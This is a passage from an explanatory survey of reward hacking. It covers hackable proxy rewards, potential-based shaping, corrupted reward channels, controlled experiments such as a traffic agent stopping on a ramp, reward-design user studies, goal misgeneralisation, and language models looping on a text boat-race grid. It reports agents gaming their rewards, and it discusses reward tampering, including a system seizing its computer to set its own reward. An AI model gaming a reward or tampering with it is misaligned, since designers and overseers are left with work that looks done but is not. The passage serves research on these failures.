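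Amodei and colleagues thought an agent might have to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward in a dangerous way. They suggested this could explain why researchers had paid the problem so little attention, and why it would matter more in future. They also expected the risk to grow as AI systems took direct control of things like industrial machinery, where people might be unable to correct a mistake in time.

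Two years later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda from DeepMind, proposed learning rewards from human feedback. It treated the boat race and the evolved creatures as failures that a better reward model could in principle prevent. It acknowledged that whether this would work in practice was arguably one of the biggest open questions about the approach. It discussed reward tampering separately and identified four things an agent might interfere with: the human feedback, the observations the reward model receives, the code that implements the model, and the computer memory that holds the reward.

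Krakovna drew a similar distinction from the cases in her list, but used "tampering" more broadly. She counted the Q\*bert agent that made the cubes blink because it exploited a faulty implementation of the score, even though it had not altered the program that awarded its points. She knew of no real case of an agent gaining control of its reward channel, the route by which the reward reaches it. She thought this was probably because the agents of the time had too limited a range of actions. That explanation seems to conflict with her own entry on the GenProg candidate, which deleted the files used to score it.

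In their 2020 article, Krakovna and colleagues warned about systems with more freedom to act. Besides the traffic system that might exploit security flaws in the road network's software, they imagined one meant to satisfy users' preferences by giving them good directions. It could also earn a high reward by nudging users towards destinations that are easier to reach, and they saw no clear line between serving a preference and changing it.

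They traced this to designers' common assumption that an agent's actions cannot affect its task specification. The assumption holds for an agent confined to a simulator. In the real world, however, every specification exists somewhere physical, such as a computer's memory or a person's head, and an agent may be able to affect it. Their most extreme example was a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. They expected specification problems in general to become harder as AI systems became more capable.

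## Mathematical results on when a proxy reward can be exploited

The boat in CoastRunners circled a lagoon because that earned more points than finishing the race. A calculation with invented numbers shows how large the difference in points can be, and how hard it is to correct by adding a reward for finishing.

### A boat race in numbers

Suppose that a race lasts at most 300 seconds. A boat that heads straight for the finishing line gets there in 60 seconds and collects 20 points from targets on the way, and the game then ends. Beside the starting line is a loop that yields 3 points every 5 seconds for as long as the boat stays in it. The two plans earn:

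looping: 3 × 300/5 = 180 points

finishing: 20 points

An agent trained to maximise points should therefore loop. If the designer adds a bonus B for finishing, a boat that finishes earns 20 + B, so B must exceed 160, eight times the 20 points earned on the course itself, for finishing to score higher than looping. The required bonus also depends on the time limit. If the race could last 600 seconds, looping would earn 360 points and the bonus would have to exceed 340.

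Even with a finishing bonus B above 160 points, an agent that can tell how much time is left scores more by looping before it finishes. It can loop for 240 seconds to collect 144 points, then use the last 60 seconds to finish and collect the 20 points on the course, for a total of 164 + B. This is 144 points more than it would get by going straight to the finish, however large the bonus is. Discounting later rewards can solve the problem. If each second of delay makes a reward count for 1% less, a bonus of 100 is enough to make going straight to the finish the best plan, because another lap earns less than the boat loses by delaying the bonus and the 20 course points.

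### Shaping rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards a designer can add without changing which policy is best. The designer first gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as how far along the course the boat is. When the boat moves from situation s to situation s′, it receives the extra reward

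F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Along a path from s₀ to sₙ, the extra rewards add up to

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)) = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

In the sum of shaping rewards along a path, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the first and last potentials remain. Parr (2024) points out in *Shaping*, a lecture at Brown University, that a path returning to its starting point therefore earns nothing extra. With discounting, the same cancellation leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the designer also sets the potential to zero once the game is over, every complete game earns an extra −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so the shaping cannot change how policies rank.

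Suppose the designer of the boat race wants to award 100 points for finishing and use the targets only to guide learning. With ordinary target points, finishing earns 120 and looping still earns 180. With a potential that rises from 0 at the start to 20 just before the line, a lap that raises the potential from 8 to 11 and back down earns 3 points and then loses them. Finishing now earns 100 and looping earns 0, so any positive reward for finishing would make it better than looping. Looping first and finishing later also earns 100, but even slight discounting makes finishing promptly better.

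Potential-based shaping cannot correct a wrong main reward. In CoastRunners, if the designer keeps the game's points as the main reward and adds a potential, looping still earns 160 points more than finishing.

Ng and colleagues traced several well-known shaping "bugs" to extra rewards that did not come from a potential. The standard example is the bicycle agent in Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, which had to learn to balance and to reach a particular place at the same time. On the usual account, repeated by the blogger FF (2021) in *Reward Shaping*, the agent received no penalty for riding away from the goal, so it could earn reward by riding in circles. Suppose that each metre of progress earned one point. On a circle 20 metres across, far from the goal, the bicycle gets about 20 metres closer during half of each lap, so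 it earns about 20 points per lap indefinitely. A reward based on a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would subtract the same 20 points during the other half of the lap.

Parr instead says that the extra reward in the bicycle example was for balancing, and that the agent might circle because turning towards the goal risked a fall. Under either account the reward fails the same test, because the agent ends a lap where it began with a net gain in extra reward. Parr's example of a safe reward for balance is a pole on a cart, with the potential set to minus the angle by which the pole leans.

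Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward that does not come from a potential changes the best policy in some task. It need not do so in every task. For example, target points would do no harm on a course without a loop. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the theorem by identifying all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a given task.

Potential-based shaping has become common in robotics and game-playing, and Parr credits the 1999 paper with changing how everybody did shaping. The guarantee covers only the best policy, which a learner may never reach, and a badly chosen potential can send the agent exploring in useless places. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential built into its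 initial estimates of how good each action is. The potential therefore acts as a first guess that experience can correct, which limits the damage.

### Two rewards that disagree

Ng and colleagues assumed that the main reward was right. Skalse and colleagues considered a designer who has only a proxy, and asked when improving a policy by the proxy could make it worse by the *true reward*, a hypothetical reward that scores the intended objective perfectly. Let J₁(π) be the average total that policy π earns under one reward and J₂(π) the average total under another. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ for which

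J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. The boat's points and a true reward for finishing are hackable because the points rank looping above finishing.

Their example of a cleaning robot shows how easily a sensible simplification of a reward can fail. The robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that counts all three rooms equally can also fail when their values differ. It is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but if the kitchen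 is worth 3, it wrongly ranks the other two rooms above the kitchen alone.

The robot in this example either cleans a room or does not, but most RL agents learn *stochastic* policies, which give each action a probability. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all such policies, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, so that every policy earns the same, or if both rank all policies in the same order. (Their abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) An agent can't learn anything from a constant proxy, and a proxy that ranks every policy as the true reward does is hardly a simplification.

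The proof relies on the fact that a policy's total is a weighted count:

J(π) = sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a)

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the average number of times the policy does so, with later times counting for less. The counts depend only on the policy, and the reward only sets their weights. The total therefore changes in a straight line as the counts change.

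With two actions, plotting the average rewards as straight lines is enough to prove the whole result. Suppose the boat makes a single choice and finishes with probability p. It earns 20p + 180(1 − p) = 180 − 160p points on average, while a true reward of 1 for finishing averages p. As p grows, the points fall and the true reward rises, so the two rewards rank every pair of policies in opposite order. Any other pair of rewards also gives two straight lines. The rewards rank all policies alike if both lines rise or both fall, and they are hackable if one rises while the other falls. Otherwise, at least one line is flat, so that reward is constant.

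With three actions, a proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order without reversing the order of any two outcomes. Suppose that a boat can win, finish last or never finish, which are worth 10, 4 and 0 to the designer, and that the proxy gives 10 for finishing in any position and 0 for not finishing. A boat that always finishes last gets 10 from the proxy but is worth 4 to the designer. A boat that wins nine races in ten and fails to finish the tenth averages 9 on both measures, so it scores lower on the proxy despite being worth more to the designer.

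The general argument is similar. Each total reward is linear in the counts, so the direction in which it rises fastest is the same everywhere. Unless two rewards share that direction, some small change of policy raises one and lowers the other. This remains true if we consider only policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because both sets still allow small changes in every direction.

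### Choosing from a finite list

An agent that must choose from a finite list of policies cannot make the small policy changes that lead to exploitation. If the boat can only win, finish last or never finish, without mixing these, the proxy that gives a reward of 10 for any finish is unhackable. This proxy is not constant, and its ranking differs from the designer's because it treats winning and finishing last as equal. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for any true reward and any finite list that contains at least two genuinely different policies.

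*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), by researchers at Edinburgh and Stanford, found a small gap in this theorem, which holds only if the policies' counts do not all lie on one line. The boat that can only loop or finish is a counterexample to the original version. A second reward must rank the boat's two policies the same way, the opposite way or equally, and with only two policies, ranking them equally makes the reward constant.

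The finite result proves that a safe proxy exists but does not identify one. In the cleaning example, checking a proxy required knowing what every room was worth, and a designer who knew that could have used the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) obtains a more usable guarantee by considering only two policies, the one that is best under a repaired proxy and a reference policy. The repaired proxy and the true reward do not rank these two in opposite orders. This is roughly what someone wants to know before replacing an existing system, but it does not cover the policies that training passes through.

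### What an agent can learn from a corrupted reward

One might hope that a sufficiently capable agent would notice that its reward was wrong and allow for the error. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, investigated when this is possible. In their model, every situation s has a true reward, and the agent observes

observed reward = C(s, true reward)

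where C is a corruption function that may alter the reward differently in each situation. In the boat race, C leaves the reward alone on most of the course but turns a true reward of 0 into a high one in the loop. The same model describes a household robot that finds it can short-circuit its reward sensor by standing in the shower, and an agent that takes over its reward channel completely. Specification gaming and reward tampering are therefore the same mathematical problem here.

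Everitt and colleagues first proved that the problem is unsolvable without assumptions about the corruption. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for any world the agent might be in, there is a mirror world in which each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r and the corruption differs just enough to make every observation identical. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If it earns a true reward of 90 out of 100 in one, it earns 10 out of 100 in the other. So every agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They did not find this surprising, since a reward that may be corrupted in any way has no connection to the true one.

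They then made the task much easier. They limited the number of corrupt situations, guaranteed that the agent could never get trapped and could stay wherever it liked, and made high rewards plentiful. Two idealised agents still failed on some tasks of this kind. One maximised the observed reward and settled in a corrupt situation. The other treated the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, which it tried to maximise. It could not find out which situations were corrupt, so it settled in the one that looked best, which was the worst choice in at least one world consistent with its observations. With ten situations at risk of being corrupt, either agent can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step.

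As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues favoured *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about a situation from somewhere else. An ordinary RL agent sees the reward for being in the shower only while it is in the shower, so nothing ever contradicts the faulty sensor. With decoupled feedback, a person might evaluate the shower after the robot has left it, or the robot might learn from stories about how people live. If reports from at most q situations are false, the agent can rely on a majority of more than 2q reports. With two unreliable situations, five reports are enough, because at least three must be correct and the correct ones agree.

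That argument fails if the reports share an error, as the human ratings of OpenAI's simulated robot hand did because they all relied on one camera angle. Views from several angles would have come much closer to meeting the theorem's requirements.

Everitt and colleagues also considered making the agent optimise less. A *quantiliser* chooses at random among options that look good, instead of taking the one that looks best. Suppose 100 situations have high observed rewards, two of them are corrupt, and one of those two has the highest observed reward. A maximiser always chooses that one, whereas a quantiliser choosing at random among the 100 picks a corrupt one only 2% of the time. The method depends on good options greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, and the agent gives up some true reward whenever the best-looking option is genuine.

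### Errors in the simulated world

Skalse and colleagues compared rewards within a fixed world, so their theorem does not apply to simulator exploits, which can occur even when the reward is good. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers these exploits by fixing the reward and comparing a simulated world with the real one. It calls the simulated world exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to the real world. The earlier proof does not carry over, because a policy's total reward depends on the physics in a more complicated way than on the reward function, but the paper reaches the same conclusion. When all stochastic policies are considered, a simulated world is exploitable unless it ranks every policy as the real world does or one of the two worlds makes all policies equally good.

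For finite lists, the conditions that guarantee a safe proxy reward do not guarantee a safe imperfect simulator. Whether some other simple condition would is still an open question.

The paper also offers a way to measure how bad the disagreement can be. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest gap between the simulator and reality in the probabilities of what happens next. Disagreements of more than ε points on both sides are impossible as long as the agent looks no further ahead than

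H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

steps, where looking ahead H steps means using a discount factor of 1 − 1/H. If δ is 1%, an agent that looks 11 steps ahead can rank two policies wrongly by at most 1 point out of a possible 11. If it looks 100 steps ahead, the limit is nearly 50 points out of 100. Small errors in the physics therefore become large errors in planning, and the formula is exact, so a better proof could not improve it without further assumptions.

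These numbers help explain why training in a learned simulator is so risky. In Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, a perfect game lasted 2,100 steps. Under the formula, limiting disagreements to 1% of the total over that many steps requires δ to be below about 1 in 200,000. The comparison is rough because the theorem concerns discounted tasks with a finite number of fully visible situations.

### Whether a learner finds the exploit and what it costs

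Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition counts every reversal in the ranking, including those that no learner would come across and those that would do no harm. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable because an agent could in principle solve climate change instead of washing dishes and earn nothing for it, but nobody needs to worry that training will lead the agent to do so.

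The label "hackable" does not indicate how badly the designer fares when the proxy is maximised, as a small change to the example of the three boats shows. The designer still values winning, finishing last and never finishing at 10, 4 and 0, but the proxy now assigns them 10, 5 and 0. A boat that wins 45% of its races and never finishes the others averages 4.5 on both rewards. A boat that always comes last is worth 4 to the designer but gets 5 from the proxy, so the proxy ranks the two boats in the wrong order and the pair of rewards is hackable. Yet the policy that maximises the proxy is to win every race, which is what the designer wants. Under the earlier proxy, which the theorem also classes as hackable, always finishing last was among the best policies and gave the designer only 4 of a possible 10.

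The theorem also doesn't show which learners will exploit a hackable proxy. Three training runs used the same hackable Q\*bert score, but only one produced the network that made the cubes blink. Predicting which run would find the bug requires knowing how the search moves through the possible policies, and Skalse and colleagues deliberately assumed nothing about that.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the 2022 condition "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the objective. It defines reward hacking using the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The height of the Lego brick would have qualified as a reasonable proxy before training. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this definition by training a policy against all the rewards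 that correlate well enough with the true one, instead of against a single proxy. The protection depends on the true reward correlating with the proxy as strongly as the method assumes.

One way to improve a language model's answers after training is to generate many responses and keep the one that a reward model rates highest. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as this selection becomes stricter. If it rises and then falls, the peak is called the "hacking threshold". The paper calls its theorem the "inevitability" of reward hacking, which is too strong, since the theorem also allows the true reward to keep rising. Because there is at most one peak, someone who can measure the true reward on a sample of answers can tighten the selection gradually and stop when the reward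 starts to fall.

A theorem about one kind of proxy can let a designer derive the exploit before training, which the general theorem on hackability does not. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proves that if a proxy scores legal answers by their surface features and does not penalise a failure to commit to an answer, the best policy under that proxy is to remain non-committal. In a small accompanying experiment, the trained model became less committal on every legal task, though the change was smaller on one where the question already contained dense legal language and vagueness could add less to the score.

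Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on how much harm a proxy can do when it omits some of the things the designer values. Under certain economic assumptions, including that each further improvement is worth less and requires giving up more of everything else, optimising such a proxy can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The agent keeps taking resources from whatever the proxy omits, long after further gains are worth much. Without those trade-offs, an incomplete proxy may do very little harm, as with a robot that has time to clean every room.

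Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. But they concluded that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable, and recommended using them only to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating it before deployment. That validation has to use a measure other than the original score, as Hodjat's check on his suspiciously short program did.

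## Controlled experiments with small agents and with reward designers

The catalogs and the theorems on hackable rewards don't show whether stronger agents exploit a faulty reward more. To test this, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, varied the agents' ability while keeping the reward the same. Reward hacking was already well known, but they thought nobody had studied it systematically.

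### The same faulty reward and stronger agents

Pan and colleagues used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote a true reward for each task and a total of nine proxies. Some proxies covered the right considerations but gave them the wrong weights. Some measured the same idea differently, such as judging congestion by average speed instead of journey time. Others covered only part of the road. The researchers trained each agent on a proxy and also scored it on the true reward. They varied the agents' ability by changing how large the neural network was, how finely the agent could choose its actions, how noisy its observations were, and how long it trained.

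For five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. For four, the true reward dropped sharply at some level of ability, when the agents began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call these shifts *phase transitions*.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a ramp. A model of human driving controls most of them, and the agent controls the rest. The designer wants short journeys but rewards average speed as a proxy. Agents with small networks merged onto the highway, while those with larger networks stopped on the ramp, which let the highway traffic flow freely and raised the average speed.

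A calculation with invented numbers shows why this pays. Suppose that 20 cars each have to travel 1 km and that one of them is on the ramp. If it merges, everyone slows to 20 metres per second and takes 50 seconds, so the journeys total 1,000 seconds. If it stops, the other 19 cars travel at 25 metres per second:

average speed: (19 × 25 + 0) / 20 = 23.75 metres per second

total journey time: 19 × 40 + T = 760 + T seconds

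where T is how long the stopped car takes to arrive. Stopping raises the average speed from 20 to 23.75, but it makes the total journey time worse as soon as T exceeds 240 seconds. A stationary car can only pull the average down by its own one-twentieth share, whereas its journey time can grow without limit.

*Correlated Proxies* reran three of the tasks and reported the true reward. The reference policy in the traffic task was a common model of human driving. Each trained policy's score is the median of five runs, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

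| Task | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward | Trained on proxy with best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed replaces journey time | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 | −10.24 |
| Glucose | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 | −47,600 |

In the traffic task, training on average speed made the true result about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. Training on the true reward more than halved the penalty, so the learning algorithm could do the task and the proxy caused the failure. Collected anecdotes seldom include that comparison. The table does not show that traffic had the worst proxy, because its rows have different units. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns against comparing gaps between proxy and true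 reward across unrelated benchmarks for this reason.

The last column shows results with an added penalty for reaching situations that the reference policy rarely reaches, such as a car waiting forever on a ramp. Penalising only unusual actions did not help in the glucose task, because an agent could give slightly less insulin each time, which looked almost normal, until the patient's glucose was far outside the healthy range. The figures in the last column somewhat overstate the benefit a designer could expect, because the researchers chose the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer with only a proxy cannot measure.

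Because of phase transitions, a reward that looks safe when tested on a weak agent may fail with a stronger one. A designer who had tried only small networks in the traffic task would have concluded that average speed was a safe proxy. The change may be abrupt because a car that merges hesitantly probably disrupts the highway more than one that merges smoothly, so the agent gains only by stopping altogether.

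Pan and colleagues wrote the proxies to study misspecification, so the five failures out of nine do not estimate how often real rewards fail. One of the failures depends on which reward one calls true. Their glucose proxy measured the patient's health risk, while the true reward also counted the cost of treatment. An agent that kept the patient healthier at greater expense could therefore count as misaligned. *Correlated Proxies* reversed this: it made health the true reward and based the proxy mainly on cost.

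Greater ability does not always make specification gaming worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found that among language models that write software, the stronger models had smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests. That study compared different models, whereas Pan and colleagues could change one property of an agent at a time.

### Attempts to measure a rate

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, generated proxy rewards at random rather than choosing them. They drew pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees. They treated one reward in each pair as the true reward and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to quite unlike it. They then optimised each proxy more and more strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first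 rose and then fell, as Goodhart's law predicts.

In another version of the cleaning robot example, the proxy gives the robot 3 points for each room it cleans and 1 for each run of a noisy floor polisher. The owner values a clean room at 2 and each run of the polisher at −1. At first, the quickest way to raise the score is mostly to clean rooms, so the owner benefits. Once every room is clean, only the polisher can raise the score further, and each run makes the owner worse off. Karwowski and colleagues give a general geometric version of this account, in which optimisation reaches a limit on what is possible and has to continue in another direction.

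The 19.3% figure has a clear denominator, but it is a share of random rewards, and designers don't choose rewards at random. It would change if the researchers mixed the rewards in different proportions. It also counts only cases in which the true reward improved before it declined. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* points out that an exploit can be present from the start, or can raise the proxy without affecting the quality of the work. Sims's falling towers are an example of the first.

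*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) is a larger study that used standard games and robot simulations. The researchers had three experts label 2,156 episodes, or single attempts at a task, and reported reward hacking in 21.3% of them. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to walk and run.

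These figures warrant considerable caution because three of the 15 environments were built to provoke reward hacking, and the study defines it more broadly than Krakovna did for her list. The study's definition includes agents that take inefficient routes, which she would have left out as merely suboptimal. The true objective in MuJoCo was energy efficiency, so an agent could count as hacking for wasting energy that its reward gave it no incentive to save.

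Some of the study's numbers are also hard to reconcile. Running five algorithms in 15 environments, with ten repetitions of each combination, should produce 750 training runs, so the 15,247 episodes average about 20 per run. Yet Shihab and colleagues say that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800. They may have recorded only a sample of episodes, but they do not say so. For episodes that no expert labelled, they relied on agreement among their own detectors, which they acknowledge is circular. The study is a useful attempt at a count, but its 21.3% figure is not a dependable rate for RL agents in general.

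### What designers do when they write a reward

These experiments began with a reward that researchers had already written or generated. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the people who write rewards. In a survey of 24 RL practitioners, 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The team then watched 30 people with RL experience design a reward for a simple task. Seventeen were PhD students, one was a postdoctoral researcher, and the rest were master's students and advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a bonus.

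In the Hungry Thirsty task, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It lives for 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It is hungry on any step unless it has just eaten, and it cannot eat while thirsty. It has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and has to return to the water to drink. The participants only had to choose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They could have given 1 point for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available learning algorithms could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added some kind of shaping.

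Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by calculating the best policy under it. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. The other 16 participants (53%) had written a reward that failed to express the task, even though the task was tiny and the researchers had told them what to aim for.

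One participant chose these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The reward is highest when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and lowest when it is both, which looks sensible. But an agent that stays at the water can collect close to 0.5 points per step, or nearly 100 points in a lifetime, without ever eating. If the food is three steps away, the agent has a 0.9³, or 73%, chance of reaching it before becoming thirsty. At nine steps, the chance falls to 0.9⁹, or 39%, and the best policy is to stay and drink.

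OpenAI's circling boat came from the same mistake, a reward for partial progress that the agent can collect indefinitely. Booth and colleagues also observed how designers came to make it. Of the participants, 83% set the reward values by ranking how good each situation was, while only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. The participant who chose the values in the table was one of the 30%, and had said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go".

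The study also looked for *overfitted* rewards, which work well with one learning algorithm or setting and badly with others. Booth and colleagues report that 68% of participants overfitted. This percentage is based on the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layout. Fifteen of them overfitted, which is half of all 30 participants. A reward counted as overfitted if another one the participant had tried gave 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 training episodes with any of three standard algorithms. The test was fairly strict, since this difference averages four steps in a 200-step life. Some gaps were much larger. One participant discarded a reward that averaged about 28 fed steps per episode under one of these algorithms and submitted one that averaged 0.2.

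Overfitting is a different problem from specification gaming. An overfitted reward may describe the task correctly and still leave the agent unable to learn it, whereas an invalid reward describes the wrong task, so an agent that learns better will stray further from what the designer wanted. A designer who judges a reward only by watching one agent train can easily confuse the two problems. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents did with them, then changed only how steeply the agents discounted later rewards and ranked the rewards again. The new ranking barely correlated with the old one (0.07, where 1 means identical rankings).

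The 53% figure is the best available measure of how often designers get a reward wrong, and the catalogs contain no comparable figure. But it comes from one artificial task and an hour's work, mostly by students. It measures how many rewards were faulty, not how many agents exploited them, because the check used the best possible policy instead of the policies the participants' agents learned. Experienced teams have more time to find such faults, but the rewards for their tasks can seldom be specified with only four numbers.

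Later studies tried to help designers by measuring how closely a reward's ranking of example behaviours matches a person's. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested this measure with 11 practitioners choosing between ready-made rewards. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) had people use it to write rewards for a simulated moon landing. The measure helped, but the participants still made 40 revisions.

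### A correct reward and a wrong goal

An agent may learn to pursue something other than the reward even when its designer has specified the reward correctly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level as skilfully as before.

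Counting coins is a poor way to measure whether an agent has learned the right goal, because an agent that ignores them still runs into many by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, and a baseline agent that was not looking for the coin got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive, not that it had partly learned the right goal.

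Running past the coin, like following the anti-expert, falls outside the catalogs' definition because it earns nothing even under the literal objective. Langosco and colleagues draw the same line between misgeneralised goals and misspecified rewards. Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment as part of the specification, so the designer can fairly be criticised for the training levels, but the behaviour still scores low and so does not meet the definition. The boundary is a little vague because, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, Langosco and colleagues' formal definition does not say how low the reward has to be.

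The experiment also identified a cause by changing only the training levels. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues found that varying its position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But there is no general rule for how much variety an agent needs. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues varied the cheese's position within a region in one corner. The agent kept relying on the cheese's location until that region was quite large.

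*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why a wrong goal can survive when few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Suppose the coin is in an unusual place in one of every 1,000 training levels, and an agent that ignores coins misses it in 45% of those unusual levels. Its average reward is then only 0.045% below the maximum, so training does very little to correct it. The paper proposes training the agent for the situations where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward, instead of for average reward. This made wrong goals less common in the experiments but did not eliminate them.

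Finding out which goal an agent has learned is harder than showing that it has learned the wrong one. The CoinRun agent had one part that chose actions and another that estimated how much reward would follow. The estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin did not noticeably change them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, so its goal did not seem to be reaching the wall, as the estimates alone might have suggested.

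In another maze, an agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow line. When later given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had been correct throughout training, but the agent could not have learned from it whether colour or shape mattered, because every target had the same colour and shape.

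## Language models tested on tasks with planted or known loopholes

A language model's training data includes text about races, and quite possibly about the boat in CoastRunners, so the model could infer the intended objective even when the score rewards something else. Researchers test whether this affects models' behavior by giving them tasks with planted or already known loopholes.

### A boat race in text

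Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small grid games that Leike and colleagues published in 2017 for studying RL agents. In one of them, a boat race, the agent moves around a track one tile at a time and earns reward for crossing tiles marked with arrows in the intended direction. It can also step onto an arrow tile, step back and collect the reward again. The game records an observed reward, which is the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted, in this case progress around the track.

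Models may have read about these games during training and might behave well only because they recognise the test. Çağatan and Zhao therefore left the objective, the reward rules and the safety problem out of the prompt, which gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves. This removes the obvious hints, but a model could still recognise the grids, which have been public since 2017. Leaving out the objective also meant that the models had to guess that they were in a race.

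Each untrained model played 100 games of up to 50 moves. The last row of the table describes smaller models after RL training on the observed reward.

| Model | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | −14.0 | −19.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.7 | 9.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −9.1 | −19.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 22.0 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 48.4 | 24.1 |
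| Qwen2.5 (7B and 14B) after RL | about 0 | about 22 |

In the GPT-5-mini game that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, the model moved back and forth between two tiles from about the 36th move to the end. Its reasoning included a remark that it had been oscillating, but it continued to do so. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a model that reasons at length before it acts, drove steadily around the track.

On average, Qwen3-235B-Thinking beat GPT-5-mini on both observed and hidden reward, so GPT-5-mini was not giving up progress to gain points. GPT-5-mini's hidden reward was also higher than its observed reward. These averages do not quite support the paper's contrast between a model that exploits the reward and one that does the task. GPT-5-mini looks more like the evolved Seaquest agents that ran out of oxygen, which simply played badly, than like OpenAI's boat-racing agent, which outscored human players.

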